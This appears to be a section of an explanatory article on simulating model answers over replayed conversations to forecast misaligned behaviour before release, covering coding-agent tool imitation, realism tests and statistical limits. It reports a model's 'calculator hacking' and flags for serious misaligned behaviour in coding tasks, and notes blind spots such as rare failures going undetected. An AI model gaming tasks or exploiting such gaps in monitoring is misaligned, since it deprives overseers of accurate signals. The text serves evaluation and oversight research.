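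### What a simulation can reveal about interactions

Because the simulation runs the assembled model, it can catch the effect of an interaction between components that no one predicted. OpenAI's automated review of simulated answers would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. This result is encouraging, but calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, so there is little evidence of how many other problems the review would catch.

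If the rate of some behaviour triples in a simulation, the result doesn't reveal whether the cause was one change, the added effects of several changes, or an interaction between them. The same is true of comparisons between models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvements to Astra's alignment ranged from its pre-training data to the grading of its answers during reinforcement learning, and the overall drop in flags doesn't show how much each contributed or whether they strengthened one another.

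Coding agents are harder to simulate than chats because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI used another language model to imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A model was then shown a real session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Perfect imitation would give 50%. This shows that the sessions look realistic to that model, which is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of how often an agent will cause harm.

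The method can miss interactions between components for two reasons. First, it usually replaces only one answer, so the earlier part of the conversation still comes from the old model. If two components cause small errors that accumulate over many turns, the simulation may miss most of the damage. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but it considers this worth further study. Second, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

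Outside auditors can use a weaker version of the method. OpenAI repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, so an auditor could roughly estimate which problems are common. Simulations based on the private conversations were also more realistic than standard tests. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the simulated sessions as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

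A developer could also measure an interaction directly by running all four versions of a system on the same replayed conversations. This would be practical for prompts, filters and tools, and possible for training changes if the developer trained the extra models. The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers with neither component or only one, and in 20 with both. Detecting that interaction with 80% power would take about 1.6 million answers, or 400,000 from each version, even if the graders made no mistakes.
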